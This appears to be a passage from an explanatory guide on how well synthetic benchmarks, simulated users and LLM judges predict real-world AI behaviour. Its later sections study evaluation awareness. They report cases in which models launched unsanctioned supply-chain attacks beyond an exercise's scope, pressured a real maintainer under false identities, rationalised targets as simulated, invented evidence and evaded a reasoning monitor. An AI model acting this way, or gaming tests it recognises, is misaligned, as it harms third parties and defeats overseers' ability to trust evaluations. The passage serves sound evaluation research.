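In the second experiment, van Elburg and colleagues fixed the search settings and compared five answer-writing models. The human and synthetic rankings often disagreed, and some values of tau were negative. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest two reasons. The synthetic questions were generally simpler and more specific, while real users often asked general or vague questions, which different models answer in very different styles. GPT-4o also wrote the synthetic questions and was one of the five models compared, so the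 questions may have suited it. The experiment can't separate these reasons, because no other model wrote a set of questions for comparison.

### Valid questions that are too easy

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negation implies, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. After many changes to the prompts, about 73% of the generated CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions followed the original rules. Sixteen language researchers compared generated items with human-written ones and often preferred the generated items, probably because those items followed the rules more closely.

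Gill and colleagues then tested five models on human and generated questions. They kept a generated question only if one of them judged it valid and at least two of three people gave the same answer.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
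| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

On DROP, every model scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones, but the ranking stayed the same, so the rank correlation (tau) is 1. On CondaQA, the gains were smaller, from 0.4 to 14.3 points, but tau is −0.2 and GPT-4o moved from last place to first. Llama led GPT-4o by 11.2 points on the human-written questions, but it gained only 0.4 points on the generated ones while GPT-4o gained 14.3, which put GPT-4o 2.7 points ahead.

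Chance may explain part of the CondaQA reversal. The scores on the human questions move in steps of almost 0.9 points, which suggests that there were a little over 100 of them, so GPT-4o was probably only one answer behind Qwen. The filter may also have made the generated test easier, because it dropped questions on which people disagreed, while the human questions kept their existing answers and weren't filtered this way.

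Gill and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests can't yet reliably replace human-written ones, even for ranking models. Their CondaQA result supports this, but on DROP the synthetic test ranked five models correctly, although its scores were about 20 points too high. The validity check couldn't have distinguished the two cases, because it tests whether each question follows the rules, and a very easy question can follow them.

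### Why some orders survive

Synthetic tests are usually easier than real ones, but the higher scores change the ranking of systems only if some systems gain more than others. One reason gains differ is that some systems are related to the model that made the test.

In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect among search systems from the 2023 Deep Learning track of TREC, a long-running series of contests in text retrieval. The test had 51 real queries, plus 18 written by GPT-4 and 13 by T5, an older Google model. Both people and GPT-4 had judged how relevant the retrieved passages were. Systems tended to score higher on the synthetic queries, which were also longer, and GPT-4 gave higher relevance ratings than the human judges did.

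Rahmani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 5,740 scores to measure GPT-4's favouritism towards GPT-based systems. When people judged the results, GPT-based systems scored 0.051 below traditional ones on mean average precision, which is higher when relevant passages are placed near the top. When GPT-4 judged them, its favouritism narrowed this gap by 0.032, to 0.019. On a second measure, NDCG, the favouritism was smaller and not statistically significant.

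These figures concern GPT-4 as a judge. Rahmani and colleagues also report that queries written by GPT-4 favour systems based on GPT-4, but they infer this from scatter plots of 18 queries, and their statistical model has no term for this bias. The synthetic and human rankings still agreed moderately to strongly overall, so the bias matters mainly when two systems have similar scores.

Whether synthetic results match real ones also depends on which part of the system varies. In van Elburg and colleagues' first experiment, the systems differed only in how many passages they could use, and more passages helped with almost any question. In their second, the systems differed in how they wrote, and a short, specific question leaves less room for those differences than a vague one. A synthetic test should therefore be most reliable when its unrealistic features have little to do with the differences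 between the systems being compared. The railway company's tidy messages might be adequate for comparing calculators, but they would be a poor basis for comparing how well models separate two journeys in one message.

The correlation between synthetic and real results also depends on which systems are compared. Even a crude test will put one system ahead of another that is 30 points worse, but the leading products a buyer is considering may be only two points apart. A correlation of 0.9 among 24 very different models is therefore weak evidence that a test can separate the top three. A designer can check by repeating the calculation for the leading systems alone, but this requires many more test items because small gaps are harder to measure.

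### Random and industrial formulas

The SAT Competition, a contest for logic solvers, ranked solvers on randomly generated formulas separately from formulas taken from practical work, such as checking chip designs. It did this for many years, most recently in 2018.

A generator can produce an unlimited supply of random formulas by choosing the variables in each clause at random, and its designer can control their difficulty by changing the ratio of clauses to variables. Industrial formulas contain repeated structures because chips and programs do. Solvers built for industrial formulas record the cause of each dead end so they can avoid it later, which saves a lot of work when the same structure recurs. On random formulas that have a solution, it often works better to start with a guess and then change one variable at a time to satisfy more clauses. That method does much worse on most industrial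 formulas, and it can't prove that a formula has no solution.

A combined ranking would have depended mostly on how many formulas of each kind the organisers included. With separate rankings, they could reward progress on random formulas, which interest researchers in their own right, without suggesting to chip designers that the winner was the best tool for their work.

### Simulated customers

When a test involves a conversation, a language model often plays the user. In tau-bench, a simulated customer asks an AI agent to change a flight booking or return a purchase. The agent passes if it leaves the company's database in the right state. (The name has nothing to do with Kendall's tau.)

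*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 tasks. Three people did each task, and the agent was the same throughout. The simulated customers were too polite and cooperative, gave most of their information at the start, and seldom sounded unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to switch quietly to another approach instead of objecting. Zhou and colleagues say this "easy mode" raises the agent's success rate above what it achieves with people.

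Their index of realism combines behaviour, task outcomes and opinions of the agent into a score from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 76, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Models trained specifically to imitate users did no better, and one scored only 47.

However, the best simulators came close to people on task outcomes. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers. The gap was 9.6 points with GPT-4o as the customer, compared with 8.1 points between different groups of people. A simulator with unrealistic manners can therefore still produce a success rate that isn't far off. But a company would learn little about how its agent copes with angry customers from a simulator that never gets angry.

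In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model that played the customer in tau-bench's 115 retail tasks. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. If a leaderboard updated its simulator between rounds, an unchanged agent could therefore appear to improve by about nine points.

They then selected 18 tasks for people to try, three at each of six difficulty levels. Difficulty was based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, from never to always, so its average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design. With participants in the United States, the average was 45.2%. Success rates at individual levels differed more. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with a simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks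 where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs.

The way Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks explains some of this. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about 33% of the time, so some tasks in the lowest group probably weren't as hard as they looked. The selection method can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because 60% is below the simulated average of 68% over all retail tasks, and tasks chosen for a below-average result should tend to improve when repeated. But each level has only three tasks, so one unusual task could still account for much of the drop.

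The overall average also hid differences between groups. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and human results was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A simulator that uses only one style of English can't show that an agent serves some customers worse than others.

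Both studies used the same agent throughout their comparisons with people, so they measure level agreement but not rank agreement. Simulated customers might overstate every agent's success by the same amount, in which case the ranking would still be correct. Testing this would require running several agents with both people and simulators, which multiplies the number of participants needed.

A simulated customer can also spoil a test by breaking its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated customer separately from the agent and checks whether it leaks information, invents facts about its situation or stops too early. If a simulated passenger volunteers a booking number that the agent was supposed to ask for, the agent may pass without doing part of its job. Designers should rerun such conversations before they count the results. The check covers only whether the simulated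 customer follows instructions, so one could pass and still sound nothing like a real passenger.

### Correcting machine-made labels

Even when the test messages are real, someone has to decide which answers are right, and language models do this much more cheaply than people. A small sample of human judgements can correct for the models' average error. This method is called prediction-powered inference, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) traces it to a 2023 article in *Science* by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues.

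Suppose a language model grades 10,000 of the railway assistant's replies, with 1 for an acceptable reply and 0 for an unacceptable one, and its grades average 0.82. People and the model then both grade another 200 replies, drawn at random from the same source. On these, the model's average is 0.10 higher than the people's. The estimator in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) subtracts this error:

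corrected mean = machine mean − average of (machine label − human label) on the checked items

The corrected mean is 0.82 − 0.10 = 0.72. This estimate is right on average no matter how biased the model's grades are, as long as the human labels are correct and both sets of replies come from the same source.

The precision depends on how consistent the model's errors are. If the model wrongly accepts 10% of all replies and makes no other mistakes, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.04, and the 200 checks give about the same precision as 430 human labels would without the model. If it wrongly accepts 15% and wrongly rejects 5%, the average error is still 0.10, but the margin grows to ±0.06. The 200 human labels alone would give about the same margin, so the 10,000 machine labels would add almost nothing.

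Each system needs its own correction. Suppose a rival assistant has a machine mean of 0.80 and the model overrates it by only 0.04. Its corrected mean is 0.76, which puts it ahead of the first assistant. Applying the first assistant's correction of 0.10 to both would keep them in the wrong order. This could happen in practice, since GPT-4 showed some preference for GPT-based search systems in Rahmani and colleagues' study.

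The method corrects the labels but can't make the messages representative. If all 10,200 replies answer synthetic messages, 0.72 is a good estimate of how often the assistant gives acceptable replies to them. People who check 200 of the replies can find wrong grades, but their checks provide no information about messages that passengers send but the generator doesn't produce.

If the synthetic messages have a different mix of types than the real ones, a company can partly correct for this by reweighting the results to match its inbox. Suppose 80% of the synthetic messages are simple and 20% are complicated, and the assistant replies acceptably to 80% of the simple ones and 40% of the complicated ones. Its average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. If half of the messages in the inbox are complicated, the reweighted average is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60. This works only if complicated synthetic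 messages are as hard as complicated real ones, and it can't supply a result for a type of message that the generator never produced. The company has to test the assistant on real messages to check for either problem.

### When synthetic items may replace real ones

How much evidence a synthetic test needs depends on what people will conclude from it. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, make this argument about language models that stand in for survey respondents. They distinguish exploring ideas, replacing people in a comparison and predicting what people will do, and object that researchers often cite evidence for the first use in support of the third. They also want researchers to choose an acceptable error before they look at the results and to report the error for each affected group.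 The same rules suit benchmarks:

1. Write down whether the test should find faults, rank systems or estimate a success rate.
2. Set the tolerances. The railway company might accept a synthetic test if its winner is at most two points worse than the best system on real messages, and trust its levels if every score is within three points.
3. Run about ten systems on both real and synthetic items. They should resemble the systems that the benchmark will rank, and the model that wrote the items shouldn't be among them.
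4. Divide the real items into two random halves and compare the two rankings. If the halves disagree with each other, the real sample is too small to judge the synthetic test.
5. Calculate how much the synthetic items raise or lower each system's score, then tau and the loss from choosing the synthetic winner. Repeat this for important groups of users and types of request.

The fourth step will often show that more real items are needed. If two systems get different results on 20% of the messages, a test on 200 messages measures the difference between their scores to within about six points either way. That is enough to notice a 21-point error in a level, but not to confirm that one system is two points better than another. Even with 800 messages, the margin is about three points, which is too wide to confirm a two-point difference.

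The results then determine what the synthetic items may be used for:

| Result of the comparison | Use of synthetic items |
|---|---|
| Order and levels are within the tolerances, including for each important group | replace real items |
| Order is within the tolerance but levels are not | replace real items for ranking; take the level from a real sample |
| The real sample is too small to tell, or the order changes unpredictably | supplement real items, which alone determine the score |
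| Real and synthetic items repeatedly give different orders | publish two scores |
| Real items of this kind hardly exist | publish a separate score for the stated scenarios |

Synthetic items can still reveal faults when used to supplement real ones. If the assistant miscalculates the refund for a partly used return ticket when answering an invented message, the company can fix the fault without knowing how many passengers hold such tickets. It can then rerun the item after each update to check that the fault hasn't returned.

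Two scores are better than a weighted total when the synthetic items cover something the real ones can't. The company's inbox may contain no claims after a derailment, but handling them well still matters, so the company could test assistants on 50 invented ones. Adding these to 200 ordinary messages would make derailments a fifth of the total score, although they are a tiny share of the work. With a separate derailment score, the company can require a minimum there and still choose the assistant that handles ordinary refunds best.

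Approval to replace real items with synthetic ones should also be temporary, because a new test generator, a new version of the simulated user or a new type of competitor can each change the gap between real and synthetic scores. The company can check for such changes by collecting a few dozen real messages every month and running them on its current assistant and its closest rivals. If the gap widens for only one of them, the company should repeat the full comparison before relying on the ranking again.

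## Where synthetic scenarios misstate safety-relevant behaviour

Suppose the railway company wants to know how often its assistant would pay a forbidden refund to a caller who falsely claims to work for the railway. It invents 100 such conversations, with a language model as the caller, and the assistant pays in five of them. The real rate could differ from 5% for three reasons:

- The invented callers may be unlike real fraudsters. If they are clumsier, the test understates the risk, and if they are more persistent, it overstates it.
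- The assistant may recognise the test and keep to the rules more strictly than it would with a customer, so the test understates the risk. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, whether or not the model mentions it.
- The assistant may conclude that the caller, the booking system and the money are all invented, so that paying harms nobody. If it then pays more readily, the test overstates the risk. Researchers call this belief simulation awareness.

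A model can believe that a scenario is fake without believing that its conduct is being tested, or the reverse. In a hacking exercise, for example, it may correctly conclude that the target computer is fake without suspecting that anyone is checking whether it stays within the rules.

### Simulated and real driving tests

Driving software does not detect tests and drive more carefully in them, so comparing simulated drives with real ones shows how much error an unrealistic scenario can cause by itself. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes running the same scenarios in a simulator and on a test track. In two scenarios that had led to unsafe driving in simulation, the car broke the safety rule in five of eight runs on the track. In one of those five runs, it braked, crept forward several times while the pedestrian hesitated, and hit the pedestrian. With only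 eight runs, the true violation rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

For scenarios that were safe in simulation, *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) puts the share that were also safe in reality at 93.3%, which fits 14 of 15 runs. On those figures, simulation and track disagreed in 4 of 23 runs, or 17%. The errors went both ways, with three false alarms and one missed danger. (The survey describes the five unsafe runs as collisions, but only one was.)

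Some of this disagreement is due to chance, because real runs also differ from each other. In one scenario, the car's smallest distance from danger ranged from 3 to 14 metres across repeats on the track, so even a perfect simulator could not have matched every run.

An overall agreement rate can also hide poor agreement on dangerous cases. *SimFusion* (2026) compares a simple simulator with a more detailed one, but not with a real car. The simulators agreed on whether the car passed in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another. But both reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. When at least one simulator reported a failure, the other agreed less than one time in ten, and the simple simulator was usually the one that missed it.

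Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, say that simulators get reflections, materials and sensor behaviour wrong, among other things. In their view, realism depends on the purpose of the test. A false reflection could ruin a test of a car's cameras but make no difference to a test of its brakes. In their research review, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi and Weissl (2026) likewise want evaluators to find out which differences between simulation and reality affect the conclusion they intend to draw.

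### Hard prompts and ordinary conversations

A test of a language model can differ from real use even when every prompt in it is real. OpenAI's safety reports include a test called Challenging Prompts, made up of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared the test's results with production traffic, the conversations users had with OpenAI's released models.

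The comparison covered nine kinds of forbidden content across three successive releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. In 13 cases, the rate of forbidden content in production changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven of them. In three others, its failure rate moved in the opposite direction, and in the remaining three, all on extremist content, it produced no failures before or after. The table gives one example of each kind of miss and one correct prediction.

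| Content and models | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 real replies |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 2.1% to 5.7% | 17.8 to 39.0 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 6.6% to 3.9% | 53.0 to 88.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 1.8% to 4.1% | 35.2 to 19.7 |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0% to 0% | 0.8 to 4.6 |

A prompt that an old model failed on shows whether a new model has the same weakness, but the new model may fail on prompts that the old one handled well. OpenAI chose its test prompts for their difficulty, so failure rates are higher on the test than in production, and the ratio between the two also changed between models. For sexual content, the test failure rate was about 125 times the production rate with GPT-5.1 and 44 times with GPT-5.2. A company that had applied the GPT-5.1 ratio to GPT-5.2's test result would have forecast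 31 failures per 100,000 replies in production, when the actual rate was 89.

The production rates are an imperfect measure, partly because another model graded the replies. The rates also often varied as much within one model's release as between two models, so some of the changes may come from different users or updated instructions.

### How recognisable the usual tests are

Williams and colleagues also measured evaluation awareness using GPT-5.2, comparing production conversations with existing tests. Some were alignment tests, which check whether a model keeps to the goals and limits people have set for it, for instance by looking for scheming or for tricks that satisfy a scoring rule without doing the task. The rest tested programming, mathematics and question answering.

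| Measure | Existing tests | Production |
|---|---|---|
| A detector labels the transcript as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The model reasons about how someone oversees or scores it | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |
| The model reasons that it is in an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

The detector, a fresh copy of GPT-5.2, read the whole transcript and classified it as a test or real use. It relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The production conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

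The first row shows that nearly every transcript contains enough clues to reveal that it is a test, at least to a reader who has been told to look for them. It doesn't show that the model noticed the clues while working or changed its behaviour because of them. The model mentioned an alignment test in at most 26.8% of runs in any group of tests. In the other runs, it may not have considered whether it was being tested, or it may have recognised the test without writing that down.

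Recognising a test affects a model's behaviour more in some tests than in others. A model may become more honest if it recognises a test of its honesty, but it has little reason to calculate differently if it recognises a mathematics contest. Williams and colleagues also found that when the model reasoned about being tested, this reasoning affected its decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed real conversations.

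A good test should cause about as much suspicion as real use does. The detector flags about 5.4% of real conversations as tests, so evaluators don't need to reduce recognition to zero. Replaying real conversations comes much closer to the real-use level than the existing tests do.

### Separating the task from the environment

An AI assistant can recognise a test from the task or from details of the simulated setting. For example, a railway's assistant might detect a test because a caller asks for something blatantly forbidden, or because every invented booking number ends in 000. The company can make the booking numbers realistic, but it can't remove the forbidden request, because the test is meant to measure how the assistant responds to it.

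Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, published in April, measured these two causes separately. They tested whether models working as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage research on AI safety. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, all of which newer models have since overtaken. A modified version of Petri, in which a language model plays the users and invents the tool results, provided the environment. Souly and colleagues then compared three sets of transcripts:

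| Set | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | ordinary work by AISI staff with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant | real |
| Ordinary tasks, simulated | the same work, summarised and done again | simulated |
| Sabotage tests | delicate research with opportunities for sabotage | simulated |

The first two sets differ only in their environment. The Claude models saw pairs of transcripts, one from each set, and had to say which came from a test. The simulated environment did little to help them identify it. The early Opus 4.5 was right 62% of the time, while most of the models scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

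The models could still tell the sabotage tests from real use. Their explanations often mentioned the high stakes and sensitive subject, so they recognised the tests mainly by the task, and more convincing tool results would not have helped. During the sabotage tests, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned in its reasoning and replies that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3% of cases, respectively.

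Souly and colleagues argue that it may do little harm if the task itself leads a model to recognise that it is being tested. The model might be just as suspicious when given the same delicate task in real use, so the test would still predict its behaviour. This argument is reasonable if the real situation would be as conspicuous as the test, but less so if an opportunity for sabotage would arise gradually over months of ordinary work, when the model would have no particular reason to suspect a test.

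Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. A judge model flagged a few runs, but people who reviewed a sample of these found only false alarms. However, the researchers acknowledge that a model inclined to sabotage might hold back whenever it suspected a test. Two of the Claude models also often refused outright to help with the research, which left them fewer opportunities to sabotage it.

When a model mentions a test, the simulator can return to an earlier point and try again, so counting only the last attempt makes awareness seem rarer than it was. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish the rate in the last attempt, the average over all attempts, and the share of runs in which any attempt showed awareness. Evaluators who publish an awareness rate need to say which of these it is.

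### A real person whom the model called simulated

In July 2026, while AISI was testing the hacking skills of several models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project outside the exercise and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer. In its reasoning, the model treated the maintainer as an invented character in the exercise. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that normally block such attacks were off for the test.

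UK AISI found actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions, mostly in a single line of activity. The incident shows that the behaviour can occur with real targets, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often it does.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (November 2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues examined whether the model had made an honest mistake. They took the model's summary of its work from just before a key step in the attack, added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and unconnected to the exercise, and had the model continue the task with simulated tools. In separate runs, they asked it directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the rules allowed it.

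With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and forbidden. But when it continued the task with all 16, it still attacked in all 25 runs. When the summary also included a section that identified the maintainer as a real outsider and forbade any attack, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the other models also sometimes attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person.

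When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave reasons that didn't support its answer. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI programming assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. It also cited dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulated world, although it was released in June 2026. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model seems to reach whatever conclusion lets it continue the task.

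This evidence goes well beyond the model's own account of its reasons, but it also comes from a simulation. Mythos 5 could have continued because it sensed the tools were fake. Järviniemi and colleagues consider this unlikely, since its reasoning raised the possibility in only 9% of runs in the simulated version of the incident. They left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of this experiment because it suspected a simulation too often.

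### The same behaviour in 100 scenarios

To find out how often models attack outside software projects, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. In each, earlier attempts had failed and the model had a permitted target. They counted how often the model took the final step of an attack on an outside project, which was to try to deliver malicious code.

| Model | Runs | Attempted the final step | Main stated reason for not completing an attack | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
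|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | forbidden or harmful | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | forbidden or harmful | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | forbidden or harmful | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | forbidden or harmful | under 10% |
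| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | forbidden or harmful | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles | under 10% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside the rules, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. A more skilful model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might have gone further. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the limit on record length.

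Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model nearly always stated, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have behaved differently with real tools. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) had already reported in September that Astra sometimes gave the simulation as its reason for attacking. But Astra described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and sometimes attacked a target it had called probably real. It also invented evidence, claiming in one run that a 64-character code had only 63 characters and must therefore be fake. Its statements about the simulation could be excuses for attacks it would have made anyway.

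Details of the scenario also affected Astra's behaviour. Souly and Fronsdal's team picked ten scenarios because Astra attacked often in them, and it reached the final step in 26 of 50 runs. After the team added one sentence forbidding anything not listed as permitted, Astra did so in 4 of 49. In the original scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs, but the harness always returned the same automated message telling it to use its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs. The attack rate might have been much lower if a person had been there to refuse. The result is therefore most relevant to agents that work unattended with loosely written rules.

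### Better alignment or better recognition

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but their reasoning also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5's reasoning did so in only 2% of runs, although the model identified the purpose of the test 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The drop in attacks could mean that the company had trained the newer models to respect the limits of a task. But if they behave well mainly because they recognise the test, they might still attack in a real exercise.

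Both explanations predict fewer attacks in the 100 scenarios, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much each contributed. Counting only the runs in which a model never mentions a test wouldn't separate the two. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the scenarios that raise the least suspicion may also give the model the least reason to attack.

The rise in attacks from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then Astra is similarly hard to interpret. The later models are more capable, so fewer practical obstacles stop them, and they also state more often that their surroundings are simulated. So although a chart of attack rates by release date would show Anthropic's models improving and OpenAI's getting worse, it would not establish that either company's models had changed how they treat real people.

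### Anthropic's own analysis

In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four other incidents, in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. A faulty set-up had left the exercises connected to the internet, although the instructions said there was no access. In July, Anthropic had said that the models in the first three incidents appeared to believe their targets were part of the simulation. It now considers that claim too strong, because it was based on what the models said they believed.

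To test how the model interpreted the evidence when it had no task to finish, Anthropic showed individual tool results from the Mythos 5 incident to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding work. These copies were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. When Anthropic added clearer signs that the system was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

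Claude Opus 4.7 attacked what it recognised was a real company, because it assumed that the exercise permitted this. It did so much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model stopped once it realised that its surroundings were real, but it continued in most runs when Anthropic reran that part of the incident, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

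Anthropic then recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. In the 100 scenarios of Järviniemi and colleagues, the two newer models had attempted the final step in only 1% and 0.3% of runs. The tests used different scenarios and counted different actions, so the results don't contradict each other, but each on its own gives a very different impression of the newer models. In Anthropic's test, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to the real world.

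Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a similar gap for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, whose most worrying behaviour appeared only after Anthropic's staff began using it under monitoring.

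The models' claims could also mislead the software that checked the models. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs, which reads a model's reasoning to find sabotage and reckless actions, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that no real system was involved. A language model that scores synthetic tests could make the same mistake, so its instructions should define a violation by the action and the rules, regardless of the tested model's claims about its surroundings.

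### Why no fixed correction works

An evaluator might hope to measure the usual error once and then adjust every later result. An invented example shows why this fails. Suppose an assistant would make forbidden payments in 10% of real cases of a certain kind. It never makes them when it recognises an alignment test, but it makes them 30% of the time when it thinks that nothing is real. Three tests differ only in how often they prompt each belief:

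| Test | Recognises a test | Thinks nothing is real | Neither | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% | 50% | 5% |
| B | 0% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 40% | 10% |

An evaluator would have to double test A's result and halve test B's to correct them. Test C's result is right only because its two errors cancel out. If the next version of the assistant recognised test C in 60% of runs and treated nothing as real in the other 40%, the measured rate would rise to 12%, even though the assistant's behaviour with real customers had not changed.

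The evaluator would also need the real rate to calculate the correction. People can estimate a language model grader's average error by checking 200 of the replies it graded, but no one can collect 200 real attacks to check a simulation against. For common and less harmful behaviour, a developer can compare forecasts with production traffic after release, but the changing ratio for sexual content shows that a correction learned from one model may not suit the next.

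Reading the model's reasoning can help identify which error is likely, but it can't supply exact percentages for a table like this one. A model can recognise a test without saying so, and Astra's miscounted code shows that a model can also state a suspicion that has no basis. An evaluator can report how often the model mentioned a test, how often it called its surroundings fake, and the rate of bad behaviour in each group of runs. If the rates differ widely between groups, the overall rate may be a poor forecast.

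### Why bad behaviour in a suspected simulation still counts

Models cannot reliably tell fake scenarios from real ones. If they could, a developer could convincingly argue that a model is entitled to treat a fake world as fake, and that Astra harms no one if it attacks only invented projects, just as nobody blames a person for robbing a bank in a video game.

In the July incident, Mythos 5 called a real person simulated and attacked them. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that a model showed simulation awareness in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, where the work was real. At that rate, the model might act as though its actions had no consequences in 7,600 of every million tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says that it is in a simulation. The attacks in the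 hacking exercises also broke instructions that applied whether or not the targets were real.

These arguments justify counting the behaviour as a fault, but not using its frequency to predict how often it will occur in real work. Astra's 32% comes from runs in which it nearly always described the tools as fabricated, a belief that seems to be rare in real work. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is even weaker evidence of how it will behave in real work, because a model that behaves well only when observed would produce the same result.

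The railway company can apply the same distinction. If its assistant pays someone posing as an employee while remarking that the booking system looks fake, the company should fix the fault before release, but it shouldn't estimate its losses by multiplying the test's failure rate by the number of callers. If the assistant refuses every payment while remarking that this must be a test, the company still doesn't know what the assistant would do with a real caller.

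## Building safety tests from real conversations

The railway company has an archive of conversations between passengers and its current assistant. Before switching to a new assistant, the company can draw a random sample of these conversations, delete the old assistant's last reply in each and have the new assistant write a replacement. If the new assistant promises a forbidden refund in 3 of 10,000 replies, the company can use that rate to forecast how often this will happen after release. The company doesn't need to invent passengers, and the conversations contain few signs of a test because they are real up to the new assistant's reply.

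This method is called deployment simulation. In its safety report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes using it on conversations with GPT-5.4. OpenAI made similar forecasts for GPT-5.6, covering both ChatGPT and its own internal use.

### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues divide the method into five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and drop the rest.
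2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, under conditions as close to the real product as possible.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
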